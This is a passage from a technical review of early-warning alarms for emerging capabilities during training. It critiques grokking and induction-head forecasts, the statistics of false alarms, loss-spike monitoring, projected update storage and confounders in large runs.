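Even these leads may be overstated. Elsewhere in the study, the steps reported for peak residuals match the midpoints of the windows, but a window's residual isn't available until the window ends, 250 steps after its midpoint. If the alarm times are also midpoints, the median lead falls to about 820 steps, and the run with a lead of 142 steps had already grokked when its alarm became available.

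Wang and colleagues also applied the rule to an earlier set of seeds, with five grokking runs and 11 others, and it raised no alarms. Over both sets, the rule detected four of ten grokking runs and raised false alarms in six of the 23 others. They describe this as sensitivity to the choice of seeds and say that the threshold is not calibrated. The rule also gave shorter leads for multiplication and sometimes failed when they changed the training share or the modulus.

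### What the training settings already reveal

All eight seeds grokked at a weight decay of 1. The held-out test had 12 negative runs, which is how many four seeds at each of the three weaker settings (0, 0.25 and 0.5) would give. Weight decay alone therefore appears to separate the positive and negative runs perfectly, whereas the residual had an AUROC of 0.93.

Some of the negative runs may also have been slow to generalize. Wang and colleagues note that without weight decay, some seeds generalized only after more than 500,000 steps. An alarm in the first 6,000 steps of such a run would hardly be a useful warning, but a slow run does not show how the residual behaves in a network that cannot generalize.

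Wang and colleagues present the residual mainly as a way to find when a transition happens, not whether it will. At a weight decay of 1, networks grokked at step 3,398 on average, with a standard deviation of 361 steps, while the five leads implied by the test have a standard deviation of about 1,090 steps. An operator with earlier runs at the same setting could forecast the grokking step about three times more precisely by predicting the average grokking step of those runs than by waiting for the alarm and adding the average lead.

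In a set of 22 runs, the largest weight norm reached during training separated grokking runs from the others with an AUROC of 0.98, while the largest residual had an AUROC of 0.41, slightly worse than chance. The norm's high AUROC is unsurprising if weight decay determines whether a run groks, since weight decay also controls the norm. Wang and colleagues also tested both signals as alarms. They set a threshold for each signal to give 50% false alarms on the earlier seeds, then applied it to four new grokking runs. The residual detected three of them, with a median lead of 274 steps, and the norm detected none.

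### Fragile windows

To check whether a high residual corresponds to a real change in the network, Wang and colleagues made small random changes to the weights during training and compared accuracy over the next 1,000 steps with that of the undisturbed run. All of these runs used a weight decay of 1.

| Size of the disturbance | Accuracy gap, high-residual windows | Accuracy gap, low-residual windows | Ratio |
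|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.107 | 0.034 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 0.090 | 0.029 | 3.1 |

The network was about three times more sensitive in high-residual windows, but there were only four of these and five low-residual windows at each disturbance size. Doubling the disturbance did not widen the gap, which suggests that something other than its size matters. Timing could explain this, because a disturbance that delays a rise from 10% to 100% accuracy by 100 steps produces an average gap of 0.09 over 1,000 steps. The high-residual windows may look fragile only because accuracy is changing quickly during them.

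Wang and colleagues then asked whether the residual was only a proxy for the weight norm. They regrouped the disturbed runs, together with a few new ones, by norm. High-residual windows had 3.8 times the accuracy gap of low-residual windows, whereas high-norm windows had 0.41 times the gap of low-norm windows, so the network was more sensitive when its norm was low. They conclude that the residual is not merely a proxy for the norm.

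This rules out a residual that rises with the norm, but not one that rises as the norm falls. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the residual and the norm moved in opposite directions in these runs. Low-norm windows had about 2.4 times the accuracy gap of high-norm ones, so a low norm predicts most of the fragility that the residual does. Separating the two signals would require windows with similar norms and different residuals.

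Acting on the alarm did not help training. When Wang and colleagues halved the learning rate at each alarm, one run in ten failed to grok and the others did not reliably grok sooner. Halving it at a fixed or random step caused no failures.

### What an alarm is worth

In the held-out test, four true alarms and six false ones give a precision of 40%. Five of the 17 runs, or 29%, grokked, so an alarm raises the probability of grokking only from 29% to 40%. The fifth grokking run also had an alarm, but it came late, and counting it lowers the share of useful alarms to four in 11.

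Precision also depends on how common the event is. If a share p of runs contains the event, then

precision = (detection rate × p) / (detection rate × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

Suppose an operator watches 1,000 runs and the event occurs in ten. At the rates from the held-out test, the alarm detects eight of the ten and also goes off in 495 of the other 990. Only eight of the 503 alarms, or 1.6%, are correct.

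A score can have an AUROC of 0.93 and still raise many false alarms, because AUROC measures only how well the score ranks the runs. Five grokking runs and 12 others form 60 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.93 means that the grokking run had the higher score in 56 of them. An alarm also needs a threshold, which a good ranking does not supply. The threshold used here, ten times the baseline, was low enough for half of the negative runs to cross it.

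Alarms that come too late to serve as warnings can also raise the AUROC. If the grokking run that the alarm missed had scored below all six false alarms, at least six pairs would have been in the wrong order, and the AUROC could not have exceeded 0.90. The reported figure is higher, apparently because the late alarm raised that run's score.

A better threshold would have caught four of the five grokking runs with at most two false alarms, if we ignore ties and timing, because only four pairs were in the wrong order. The table compares this best case, which we can identify only after seeing the outcomes, with the rule Wang and colleagues chose in advance.

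| Share of runs with the event | Precision of the chosen rule | Precision with two false alarms in 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 29% (the held-out test) | 40% | 67% |
| 10% | 15% | 35% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.48% |

Even the better threshold gives mostly false alarms when the event is rare. AUROC and the false-alarm rate don't show this because they don't depend on how common the event is. AUROC also gives equal weight to every pair of runs, while an operator watching for rare events cares mainly about the few negative runs with the highest scores.

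If the event occurs in 1% of runs, an alarm that detects 80% of events would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% for half of its alarms to be correct. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 370 negative runs with no false alarms. Twelve negative runs are far too few, even with a rule frozen in advance and purpose-built runs like those Howe uses. A less accurate alarm could still be worthwhile if responding to it takes little work, for example if it only prompts an extra evaluation of the current checkpoint.

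## Pre-registered forecasts of emerging capabilities

Wang and colleagues fixed their alarm rule before testing it, but they had only 12 negative runs, and weight decay alone seemed to separate these from the runs that grokked. Howe tried to remove both weaknesses. Howe pre-registered each test, publishing the rule and the predictions before producing the runs, and also trained networks that could not acquire the ability in question. Most of the alarms eventually failed on grokking, but one succeeded on small language models.

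### What a scored forecast requires

Scoring an alarm requires an event with a definite date. Howe defines the event by absolute criteria, such as a fixed level of performance. Earlier versions used the step at which a run reached half of its own maximum score, and this failed twice. In one public language model, an outlier late in training raised the maximum and so changed the date. An operator also couldn't use that definition during training, because nobody knows a run's maximum until training ends.

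Each run allows one alarm, and an alarm after the event gets no credit for lead time. Howe sets thresholds on one group of runs and scores them on another, with a 5% cap on the false-alarm rate and at least five negative runs in each group. Howe added this minimum after fitting a threshold to a single negative run. With only five negative runs, the cap permits no false alarms, and a rule that raises none could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence.

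Howe reports both lead time and rank correlation, because a rule that detects the event only as it happens can rank the runs perfectly without giving any advance warning.

### Alarms on altered grokking runs

Howe first analysed 466 existing runs, in which transformers learned modular arithmetic or simpler networks learned to classify MNIST digits. Many of these runs used altered training procedures, which changed the time to generalization by a factor of up to about 100.

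One alteration, from Howe's companion study *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, adds an objective that pulls together the network's internal representations of chosen groups of examples. A follow-up, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026), tested further groupings. The task was always addition modulo 97, with the same weight decay.

| Examples grouped by | Runs that generalized within 50,000 steps |
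|---|---|
| Same sum, a + b | 22 of 30 |
| Same difference, a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Swapped order, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 | 15 of 15 |
| Similar size of a and of b | 1 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |

Random groups and groups by size thus give negative runs with the same weight decay as the successful ones. These may not all be true negatives, because several of the runs grouped by size had substantial test accuracy when they stopped. Howe concludes that the grouping delayed generalization more than it prevented it.

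On MNIST, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay, with no alarms in blocked runs. On new, pre-registered runs, its lead was 18,000 steps, against a target of 5,200. But when Howe fitted the forecasters only to unaltered runs and tested them on altered ones, the combined forecaster's performance collapsed, and an alarm based on the weight norm had a median lead of zero. Some alterations hold the norm at values where an ordinary network never generalizes, so an alarm set to the usual norm misses the event. The alterations also disrupted the features that had kept false alarms down.

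A simpler signal, based only on the content of the network's representations, still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms when negative runs resembled successful ones. Howe then combined it with a range of norms that permit generalization, taken from earlier experiments rather than fitted to the data. This combined rule gave 12,400 steps of warning and missed no events. Fitted thresholds did not transfer between arithmetic and MNIST in either direction.

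On arithmetic, no forecaster met the 5% cap. Some blocked runs formed the structure that generalization needs but did not generalize, and they showed stronger signs of progress than successful runs did before generalizing. The companion study had reported that this structure formed before generalization and predicted it in all 95 runs, but that finding was retrospective and did not yield a usable alarm.

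### The spectral probe that detected the intervention

In the grokking study, a "label-free spectral probe" looked far better than the other signals, with a lead of 34,200 steps in validation. Howe then tested it on fresh runs under a pre-registered rule, and it raised false alarms in blocked runs. A run-by-run check showed that the probe had largely detected the intervention rather than the approach of generalization.

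An objective that pulls representations together changes their spectrum from the start of training. If many of the altered runs later generalize, this early change looks like a very long warning, but it is a false alarm in any altered run that never generalizes. The lead of 34,200 steps also fits this explanation, because unaltered arithmetic runs in the companion study generalized after a median of 19,950 steps. A lead that long could only have come from runs that were much slower than usual.

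Howe does not define the probe or state whether it used updates. "Label-free" implies that it did not need the correct answers, but "spectral" could have any of its three meanings. The companion study logged the weight norm, the scale of the outputs and several measures of representations, but no gradients or updates. One of these measures, the share of the number embeddings' Fourier power in the eight strongest frequencies, fits the description, since it is spectral and requires no labels. Those frequencies are across input numbers, not over training, so if this was the probe, its failure is not direct evidence about the frequencies of updates. The failure does show that a good result on held-out runs can disappear when the negative runs change.

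### Induction heads and their precursor

For language models, Howe chose an ability whose mechanism researchers already understood. An attention head is a transformer component that, at each token, draws information from earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that helps the model continue repeated sequences. If the text contains A B and later A again, the head attends to the B that followed the first A and makes the model more likely to predict B.

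This takes two steps. A previous-token head in an earlier layer records, at each position, which token came just before, so the position of B carries the information "preceded by A". The induction head then attends to the position whose record matches the current token, and copies the token there, B. The previous-token head is therefore a precursor that the induction head depends on, and an ordinary one-layer transformer has no earlier layer to put it in.

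*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Olsson and colleagues that supports this account. They built previous-token information directly into the attention calculation. One-layer models then learned to benefit from long contexts, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models learned to do so earlier.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, showed that the training settings already predict roughly when induction heads form. With batch size B and context length C, they found

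number of updates ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37·C^0.62)

For B = 16 and C = 1,024, this gives about 2,800 updates. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986, but part of that correlation is automatic because both counts equal the number of updates times B·C. The formula gives the same prediction for every random seed. Howe asked whether a signal inside the network could explain the remaining differences between seeds.

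### Thirty runs with different seeds

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which each word depends on the one before and some stretches of text repeat. The event to be forecast was the step at which repetition lowered the model's loss by at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. A 2-nat drop means that the model gave the correct tokens about 7.4 times as much probability. The alarm went off when an attention head in the first layer placed at least 10% of its attention on the previous token.

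This alarm and one based on the training loss both had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the event, but the median lead was 975 steps for this alarm and 50 for the loss alarm, even though Howe chose the best threshold for the loss in hindsight. Howe had planned to compare the signals by rank correlation alone. The loss alarm ranked the runs so well because it went off as the event was happening, and in one case 25 steps after it. Early, partial copying had a rank correlation of −0.03 with the event, so the first signs of the ability did not predict when it would arrive.

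The precursor also predicted the events more accurately than a forecast based on earlier runs, which the alarms of Wang and colleagues and of Sivasankar mostly failed to do. The 30 events occurred between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so always forecasting the middle of that range would be wrong by up to 875 steps. The precursor's alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps before each event, so forecasting the event 975 steps after the alarm was never wrong by more than 150 steps.

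Howe turned this into an interval by measuring the errors on 15 seeds and applying them to the other 15. With so few calibration runs, a nominal 90% interval has to be as wide as the largest error. The resulting intervals were typically 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 test runs.

Howe's negative runs were ten models trained on the same language without repetition, which gave them no reason to learn copying, and five models with only one layer. None raised an alarm. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in the ten models without repetition and cause false alarms, but its score never rose above 0.061. Their language could be learned from the current word alone, so looking at the previous word brought no benefit.

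### Blind tests

Howe then froze the rule, including the interval from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and applied it once to each of two new setups.

| Change from the original setup | Events inside the interval | Rank correlation | Median lead (steps) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0.988 | 1,012 | 0 of 3 |
| New language with different word-pair statistics | 9 of 10 | 0.952 | 988 | 0 of 3 |

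These are the strongest results so far for any alarm in this field, but both changes happened to have little effect on the pace of learning. Halving the learning rate made the gap between precursor and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Forecasts based on the fixed interval would have missed those events.

Across 80 runs, the alarm came a median of 84% of the way to the event, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio. The new rule forecasts that the event will occur between 1.11 and 1.36 times the training step of the alarm. It passed a third blind test, at a new learning rate, on all five runs with no false alarms.

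The ratio is more robust but much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the fixed gap gives an interval of 300 steps, while the ratio gives one of 1,375 steps, from step 6,105 to step 7,480. The ratio's interval is nearly as wide as the 1,750-step range in which the original 30 events fell. The fixed gap is better for settings the operator has used before, and the ratio is safer for new ones, though it adds less to what earlier runs would suggest.

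### A language that fools the precursor

The previous-token head had caused no false alarms in a language where it was useful only for copying. Howe next designed a language in which the next word also depended partly on the word before the current one, so that a previous-token head was useful by itself. In ten runs where copying could not develop, the head still formed, between steps 650 and 4,400, and caused a false alarm in all ten, as Howe had predicted.

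A rule based on early signs of copying was also unreliable, raising false alarms in two of ten runs. Howe therefore required both signals at the same evaluation. This combined rule, also fixed in advance, raised no alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that did learn to copy, it ranked the events perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

The second condition probably determined when these alarms came. If they also came at about 84% of the time to the event, a lead of 1,900 steps puts them around step 10,000, long after the previous-token head had formed in the blocked runs. The combined rule would then depend on the first traces of the ability itself, which had not helped predict timing in the original language. An operator would have to find out which of the two conditions is reliable in each new setting.

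Across all the experiments, the combined rule raised no false alarms in 33 purpose-built negative runs. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. If the event occurs in 1% of runs, that rate would need to be 0.8% for half of the alarms to be correct.

### Public language models

The precursor also came first in much larger models. Howe examined five versions of Pythia with 70 to 410 million parameters. After 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score was already 0.37, but copying was practically absent. At the next checkpoint, after 2.1 billion tokens, all five could copy. In the first generation of OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, the score was 0.43 after 8 billion tokens, but copying reached the 2-nat criterion only at 12 billion. OLMo-2 had a score of 0.22 and no copying after 1 billion tokens, and it could copy by the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion.

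The OLMo result is a little surprising. Aoyama and colleagues had left these models out because they expected induction heads to form before the earliest OLMo checkpoint, which was saved at about 4 billion tokens.

Checkpoint spacing is a bigger obstacle to testing forecasts for individual seeds on public models than a lack of repeated runs. Howe argues that such tests are impossible because there is only one run per configuration, but *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes. However, Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, when all five of Howe's models learned to copy, so runs that learned to copy a few hundred steps apart would look the same.

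### Is emergence abrupt?

An early warning is most valuable if abilities really appear suddenly. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a "mirage" produced by the choice of metric, an argument that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes. For example, a ten-token answer might count as correct only if every token is right. As the probability of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, so the score seems to jump even though the underlying skill improves smoothly.

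If this were the full explanation, a smoother metric would be the best early warning, and gradient analysis would be unnecessary. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) found evidence for that view. In small models trained on eight algorithmic tasks, the log-probability of the correct answer passed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50%. Accuracy was usually between 0 and 15% when the log-probability passed its midpoint, so Billa does not count the rise in log-probability as acquiring the ability, but a monitor could still use it as a warning.

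Continuous metrics do not always give earlier warning of a new capability. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) measured the margin between the likelihoods that models assigned to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For most grammatical rules, this margin grew over the same stretch of training as accuracy did, so tracking it would have added little warning. Smoother metrics can also be hard to devise, as CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out.

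Some jumps persist under continuous metrics. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that abilities appear once the pretraining loss falls below a threshold, whichever type of metric they used. The loss would then be a warning signal, provided the threshold was already known from earlier models.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both camps. They took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer, and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, the runs split into two clusters. One scored almost zero because it never learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The loss showed the same split (p < 0.001), so the accuracy threshold did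 not create it. With 5% questions most runs failed, and above 20% they all succeeded. In their experiments on addition, the share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, even where the most common outcome jumped. A plot with one run per size can therefore show a sudden jump even though the odds of success changed gradually.

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the same randomness during training. Pythia models with different seeds learned to continue a repeated pattern at widely different steps, and some of the smaller ones never did. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two checkpoints. Although probability is a continuous metric, this jump alone does not refute the mirage argument. If the probability grew tenfold at every checkpoint, from 0.01% to 0.1%, 1% and 10%, its curve would seem to rise suddenly even though the loss fell by the same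 2.3 nats each time.

Their intervention is more convincing. They copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that had the ability into the checkpoint before it. This gave the earlier model most of the ability, so it had mainly lacked those attention patterns. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, offer weaker evidence. In a single 3.6-million-parameter model, they found an abrupt change in the words it produced that did not appear in the loss. But part of their measurement was a count of correctly spelled words, and a word is correct only if every letter is, which is the kind of threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues warned about.

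A visible jump can also have gradual causes inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work by Singh and colleagues in which many attention heads slowly developed induction-like behaviour and their combined effect produced a sharp change. In such cases, internal measurements could give early warning of a real jump.

Random outcomes make warnings more necessary, because an operator cannot infer from one run whether or when the next will acquire an ability. They also produce runs that fail to acquire the ability under the same settings as the successful ones, which most grokking studies lack.

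### Generic signals and known mechanisms

Howe's successful alarm measured a specific part of the mechanism. Billa tested signals that don't require knowing the mechanism. The main one was the effective rank of a model's representations. In every case tested, it fell to a minimum and recovered before the model learned a hard task. Billa also measured the effective rank of the gradients for 200 examples, but this changed before the ability appeared in only three of eight cases.

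The first signal's perfect record is weaker evidence of predictive power than it appears. The effective rank collapsed within the first 1,000 steps for every task and model size, whereas models learned the hard tasks, at medium difficulty, between steps 2,600 and 6,900. The end of learning-rate warm-up, at step 1,000, also preceded all of these acquisitions. Models acquired the ability in 142 of 144 combinations of task, difficulty and size, so there was almost no chance of a false alarm.

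Billa's work on Pythia contains one exception. The 2.8-billion-parameter model reached 50% accuracy on a logic task by the end of training, and its effective rank had collapsed and recovered tens of thousands of steps before the ability began to appear. The 410-million-parameter model had a similar collapse at the same early step, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%. Using this signal to predict the ability would have produced a false alarm for the smaller model.

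These results favour signals tied to a known mechanism. An induction head needs information about previous tokens, so the formation of a previous-token head is evidence about what the network can learn next. A generic spectrum can respond to any reorganization, including one that the operator caused. But nobody has compared the two approaches directly. Update spectra might have given a useful warning in the language-model runs, but Howe did not record the updates' power spectrum or spectral edge ratio. Those runs would be a good place to test both measures because they are small and already include negatives.

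Howe's evidence is limited to one ability in two-layer models trained on artificial languages, plus public models that confirm only the order in which the precursor and the ability appear. Induction is also an unusually favourable case because researchers had worked out its mechanism years earlier. For most abilities that would worry an operator, no precursor is known, and it may be hard to build a negative run without knowing what the ability depends on.

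## Large training runs: observations and the needs of oversight

Engineers who train large language models already monitor the gradient norm at each step, mainly to catch runs that are failing. The norm is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries. A surge in it often accompanies a loss spike, an abrupt jump in the training loss that may fade on its own or ruin the run.

### Loss spikes and gradient norms

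"PaLM: Scaling Language Modeling with Pathways" (2022) reports that the loss of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, spiked about 20 times at irregular intervals despite gradient clipping, which scales the gradient down whenever its norm exceeds a limit. After each spike, the developers returned to a checkpoint from about 100 steps earlier and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not recur. The skipped batches caused no spikes when the developers trained on them from a different checkpoint. The spikes were therefore caused by a combination of particular data and a particular state of the model.

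A surge in the gradient gives little warning of instability. The developers of GLM-130B, a 130-billion-parameter model from 2022, found that training usually collapsed a few steps after the gradient norm spiked. In 2023, Wortsman and colleagues found that loss spikes in models trained on images and text came one to eight steps after the Adam optimizer's estimate of gradient size became too low.

The running estimate by which Adam divides each step can adapt too slowly. Suppose that one parameter's gradient has long had size 1 and a random sign, and then jumps to 10 and keeps the same sign. With Adam's usual coefficients of 0.9 for momentum and 0.999 for the squared gradient, the update k steps after the jump, in units of the learning rate, is about

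10·(1 − 0.9ᵏ) / √(0.999ᵏ + 100·(1 − 0.999ᵏ))

Before the jump, a typical update was about 0.23 in size. Under the formula, the update climbs to 5.1 after 18 steps, because the momentum has almost caught up with the new gradient while the denominator still mostly reflects the old one. Shortening the denominator's memory by lowering its decay rate from 0.999 to 0.95 keeps the update from exceeding about 1.1.

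Better optimizers may make such alarms less necessary. In 2025, Moonshot AI reported that it had trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The optimizer used in that run rescales some attention weights when the scores they produce grow too large.

Frequency analysis does little to help detect a sudden surge in the gradient norm. By Parseval's theorem, the squared gradient norms in a window add up to the total power over all parameters and frequencies. A surge that lasts one step spreads its power evenly across all frequencies. If one gradient in a window of 1,000 is ten times as long as the others, the norm rises tenfold at that step, but the power at each frequency rises by only about 10% on average.

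### Failing runs and new capabilities

An alarm for failing runs is much easier to test than one for new capabilities. A loss spike becomes obvious within minutes, and a run like PaLM's contains many, separated by long stable periods. Engineers can therefore measure both detections and false alarms within a single run. A new capability usually appears once, if at all, and may go unnoticed until someone tests for it.

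The two alarms also differ in how many errors are acceptable. Suppose a run of 500,000 steps has 20 loss spikes, and a detector goes off wrongly at 0.1% of steps. It raises 500 false alarms, or 25 for every real spike. Skipping a batch at each false alarm would waste 0.1% of the data, but running a capability evaluation at each one would mean 500 unnecessary evaluations.

A model can also lose abilities. Howe found that the smallest Pythia model learned to continue repeated sequences and later partly lost the attention pattern behind this skill. Its score for that pattern fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. One skill can decline without the whole run appearing to fail, so an alarm on the overall loss or gradient norm could miss it.

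### The cost of recording updates

Each update to a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 280 GB at four bytes per parameter. Saving every update in a run of 500,000 steps would take 140 petabytes. But the operator needs only the most recent updates to compute the spectral edge ratio during training. If 1,000 processors each hold a thousandth of the model, a window of ten updates takes up 2.8 GB on each processor. The operator can compute the 55 dot products exactly, keep them, and discard each update as it leaves the window.

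Random projection serves researchers who want to analyse the series later. It replaces an update δ of p numbers by d numbers, each of which is the dot product of δ with a random vector:

yⱼ = φⱼ·δ, for j = 1, …, d

If the entries of each φⱼ are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, the squared length of y equals that of δ on average. Xu generates the random vectors from a stored seed when needed instead of storing them. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a window of 20 updates, Xu suggests keeping about 200 numbers per update, which take up 800 bytes.

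The computation is also small. Producing 1,000 numbers takes about 140 trillion operations for a 70-billion-parameter model. An ordinary training step uses roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a batch of four million tokens takes about 1.7 million trillion operations. Generating the random vectors takes additional computation, but the total should stay well under 0.1% of the step. Each processor can project its own part of the model, and the processors then add up their results.

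The same method works for frequencies over training time. Because projection is linear, the Fourier transform of the projected series equals the projection of the full series' Fourier transform. The estimated power at each frequency is correct on average, with a standard error of at most √(2/d) for d numbers, which is 14% for 100 numbers and 4.5% for 1,000. Keeping 1,000 numbers at every step of the 500,000-step run would take 2 GB and avoid the sampling limit of widely spaced checkpoints. Storage is therefore little obstacle to large developers testing low-frequency power as a warning signal.

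An operator might be able to monitor a run using only part of the model. In Xu's GPT-2 run, the ratio computed from the attention weights of the first four layers had a correlation of 0.92 with the validation loss, compared with 0.87 for all parameters. Those weights make up less than 8% of the model. But the layer groups all underwent the same change of data and learning rate, so their agreement does not show that monitoring any of them would reveal a new capability.

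### Projection error and the size of the signal

Xu measured how much projection changes the spectral edge ratio for windows of ten updates. The errors below are relative to the ratio computed from the full updates.

| Numbers kept per update | Mean error, 51-million-parameter model | Largest error, same model | Mean error, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.6% | 22.4% | Not reported |
| 100 | 7.4% | 20.2% | 5.7% |
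| 200 | 5.4% | 17.0% | Not reported |
| 500 | 3.0% | 10.5% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 6.4% | Not reported |

Whether these errors are small depends on how far the ratio rises above 1, its value when updates are equally strong in every direction. In the smaller model the ratio averaged 1.36, or 0.36 above 1. A mean error of 7.4% is 0.10, and the largest error would be 0.27. In GPT-2 the ratio averaged about 1.08 and peaked at about 1.13, so an error of 5.7% is about 0.06, more than the difference between the average and the peak.

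Projection can also make equal singular values unequal. Ten perpendicular updates of equal length have ten equal singular values. After projection to 100 numbers, random matrix theory predicts that these values will range from about 0.7 to 1.3 times their original size, with neighbouring values differing by 6 to 7% on average. Most of the excess above 1 in GPT-2's average ratio of 1.08 could therefore come from projecting updates that have no structure. With 1,000 numbers, the average difference falls to about 2%.

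Projection can still be useful despite these errors. Two neighbouring windows share nine of their ten updates, so much of the error is the same in both, and a sudden change in the ratio may be more reliable than its level. Keeping more numbers also helps. If the error keeps falling roughly as 1/√d, reducing it to a tenth of GPT-2's signal would take about 5,000 numbers, or 20 KB per update. Xu recommends keeping 100 to 200 numbers, but the storage this saves is negligible for a large developer.

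A further test suggests that the measure is least stable when an operator would need it most. Xu split each GPT-2 window into odd and even updates and checked whether the largest ratio fell at the same position in both halves. It did in 42 of 50 windows, and the exceptions were concentrated just after the training data changed.

### Confounders in a real run

Developers change many settings during a large run. They usually raise the learning rate from near zero during a warm-up and lower it later. They may increase the batch size, change the data mixture, or restart after a hardware failure or a loss spike. After pretraining, they switch to reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by producing answers and receiving rewards. Each of these changes can alter the updates even if the model gains no new capability.

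The table shows some effects in simplified cases. In the first three rows, the random parts of different updates are perpendicular, and in the third, a shared drift makes up 10% of each update's squared length.

| Event | Quantity | Normally | During the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up from zero in equal increments | Largest ratio in the first ten updates | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Linear decay to zero | Largest ratio in the last ten updates | 1.00 | 2.00 |
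| New data mix with a perpendicular drift | Largest ratio when half the window is new | 1.45 | 1.25 |
| Restart without Adam's running averages | Length of the first update | 1 | 4.4 |
| Success rate in reinforcement learning rises from 50% to 90% | Share of problems that affect the gradient | 99% | 57% |

In the first row, the ten updates have lengths proportional to the integers from 1 to 10. Because the updates are perpendicular, their singular values are in the same proportions, so the largest ratio between consecutive singular values is 2/1. The end of a linear decay has the same lengths in reverse order, so it gives the same ratio.

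The new data mix produces a false collapse. Before the change, there is one strong direction with a ratio of 1.45, as in the earlier drift example. When the window holds five updates with the old drift and five with the new one, there are two strong directions and the ratio falls to √(1 + 5·0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.25. It returns to 1.45 once the window contains only new updates. A change of data may well lead to new abilities, but the ratio would dip even if it did not.

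If a checkpoint doesn't include Adam's running averages, the first step after a restart changes every parameter by the full learning rate, whereas noisy gradients normally give steps of about 0.23 times the learning rate. Saving the averages prevents this large first step. But if the run goes back 100 steps, a monitor that continues its old window would also record the jump from the discarded parameters to the restored ones, so the operator should start a new window after each rollback.

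The reinforcement-learning row is for a common method in which the model answers each problem eight times and training reinforces the answers that score above that problem's average. A problem contributes nothing to the gradient if all eight answers are right or all are wrong, because none is above average. With a success rate p, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. The number of problems that contribute falls as the model masters them and changes whenever the developer adds easier or harder ones, so a threshold from pretraining has no obvious meaning here.

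The GPT-2 data change shows how such confounders can combine, because it coincided with a new learning-rate schedule and a move from an Nvidia H100 to an Apple M4 Max. The correlation between ratio and loss was about −0.95 in short stretches of late pretraining, between 0.70 and 0.90 after the change, and negative again when the model began to overfit. Each correlation uses only seven heavily overlapping windows, so its size means little, but the reversal is a serious problem for any fixed rule because a rising ratio can accompany improvement in one stage and deterioration in another.

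An operator could correct for many of these effects by recording the learning rate, batch size, data mix and restarts alongside the updates. The operator would still need to know whether and how the ratio changes when a capability appears.

### Calibrating an alarm on one run

A large developer may train only one model at a given scale with a given recipe. If the alarm sounds and no new ability appears, the developer has one possible false alarm, though the ability might have appeared with more training. If an ability does appear, the developer has one success. Neither result gives a useful estimate of the false-alarm rate, which requires runs in which no new ability appears.

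Researchers can produce negative runs with less compute by training smaller models. To show with 95% confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 5%, they need 59 negative runs without a false alarm. If each used 1% of the large run's compute, all 59 together would use 59% of it. Howe's method of removing the relevant training data may not work for an ability such as planning a cyberattack, because researchers may not know which data to remove, and removing much of it could change the model in many other ways.

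Rules fitted to small models may also fail at scale. Howe's fixed warning interval failed when the learning rate or batch size changed, and Howe warns that a monitor tuned to avoid false alarms can go "blind exactly when the recipe changes". Moving from a small model to a large one changes much of the recipe at once.

Another weakness of a generic alarm is that it does not name the ability it predicts. Suppose that 20 abilities appear at random times during a run. An alarm that sounds at a random time before the last 5% of the run has a 64% chance of being followed by at least one of them within the next 5% of training. A developer who looked for new abilities after each alarm could therefore credit a useless signal with many successes. To avoid this, someone has to name the ability and the forecast period before the alarm sounds.

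### From alarm to decision

An alarm matters for oversight only if it leads to some action. The amount of warning each action needs depends on the organisation. The following figures are for a hypothetical 70-billion-parameter run that takes 10 seconds per step.

| Action | Assumed time needed | Lead in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Save the full training state | 84 seconds | 9 |
| Run automated capability tests | 12 hours | 4,320 |
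| Check the alarm and decide on a pause | 1 day | 8,640 |
| Bring in outside evaluators for fuller tests | 5 days | 43,200 |

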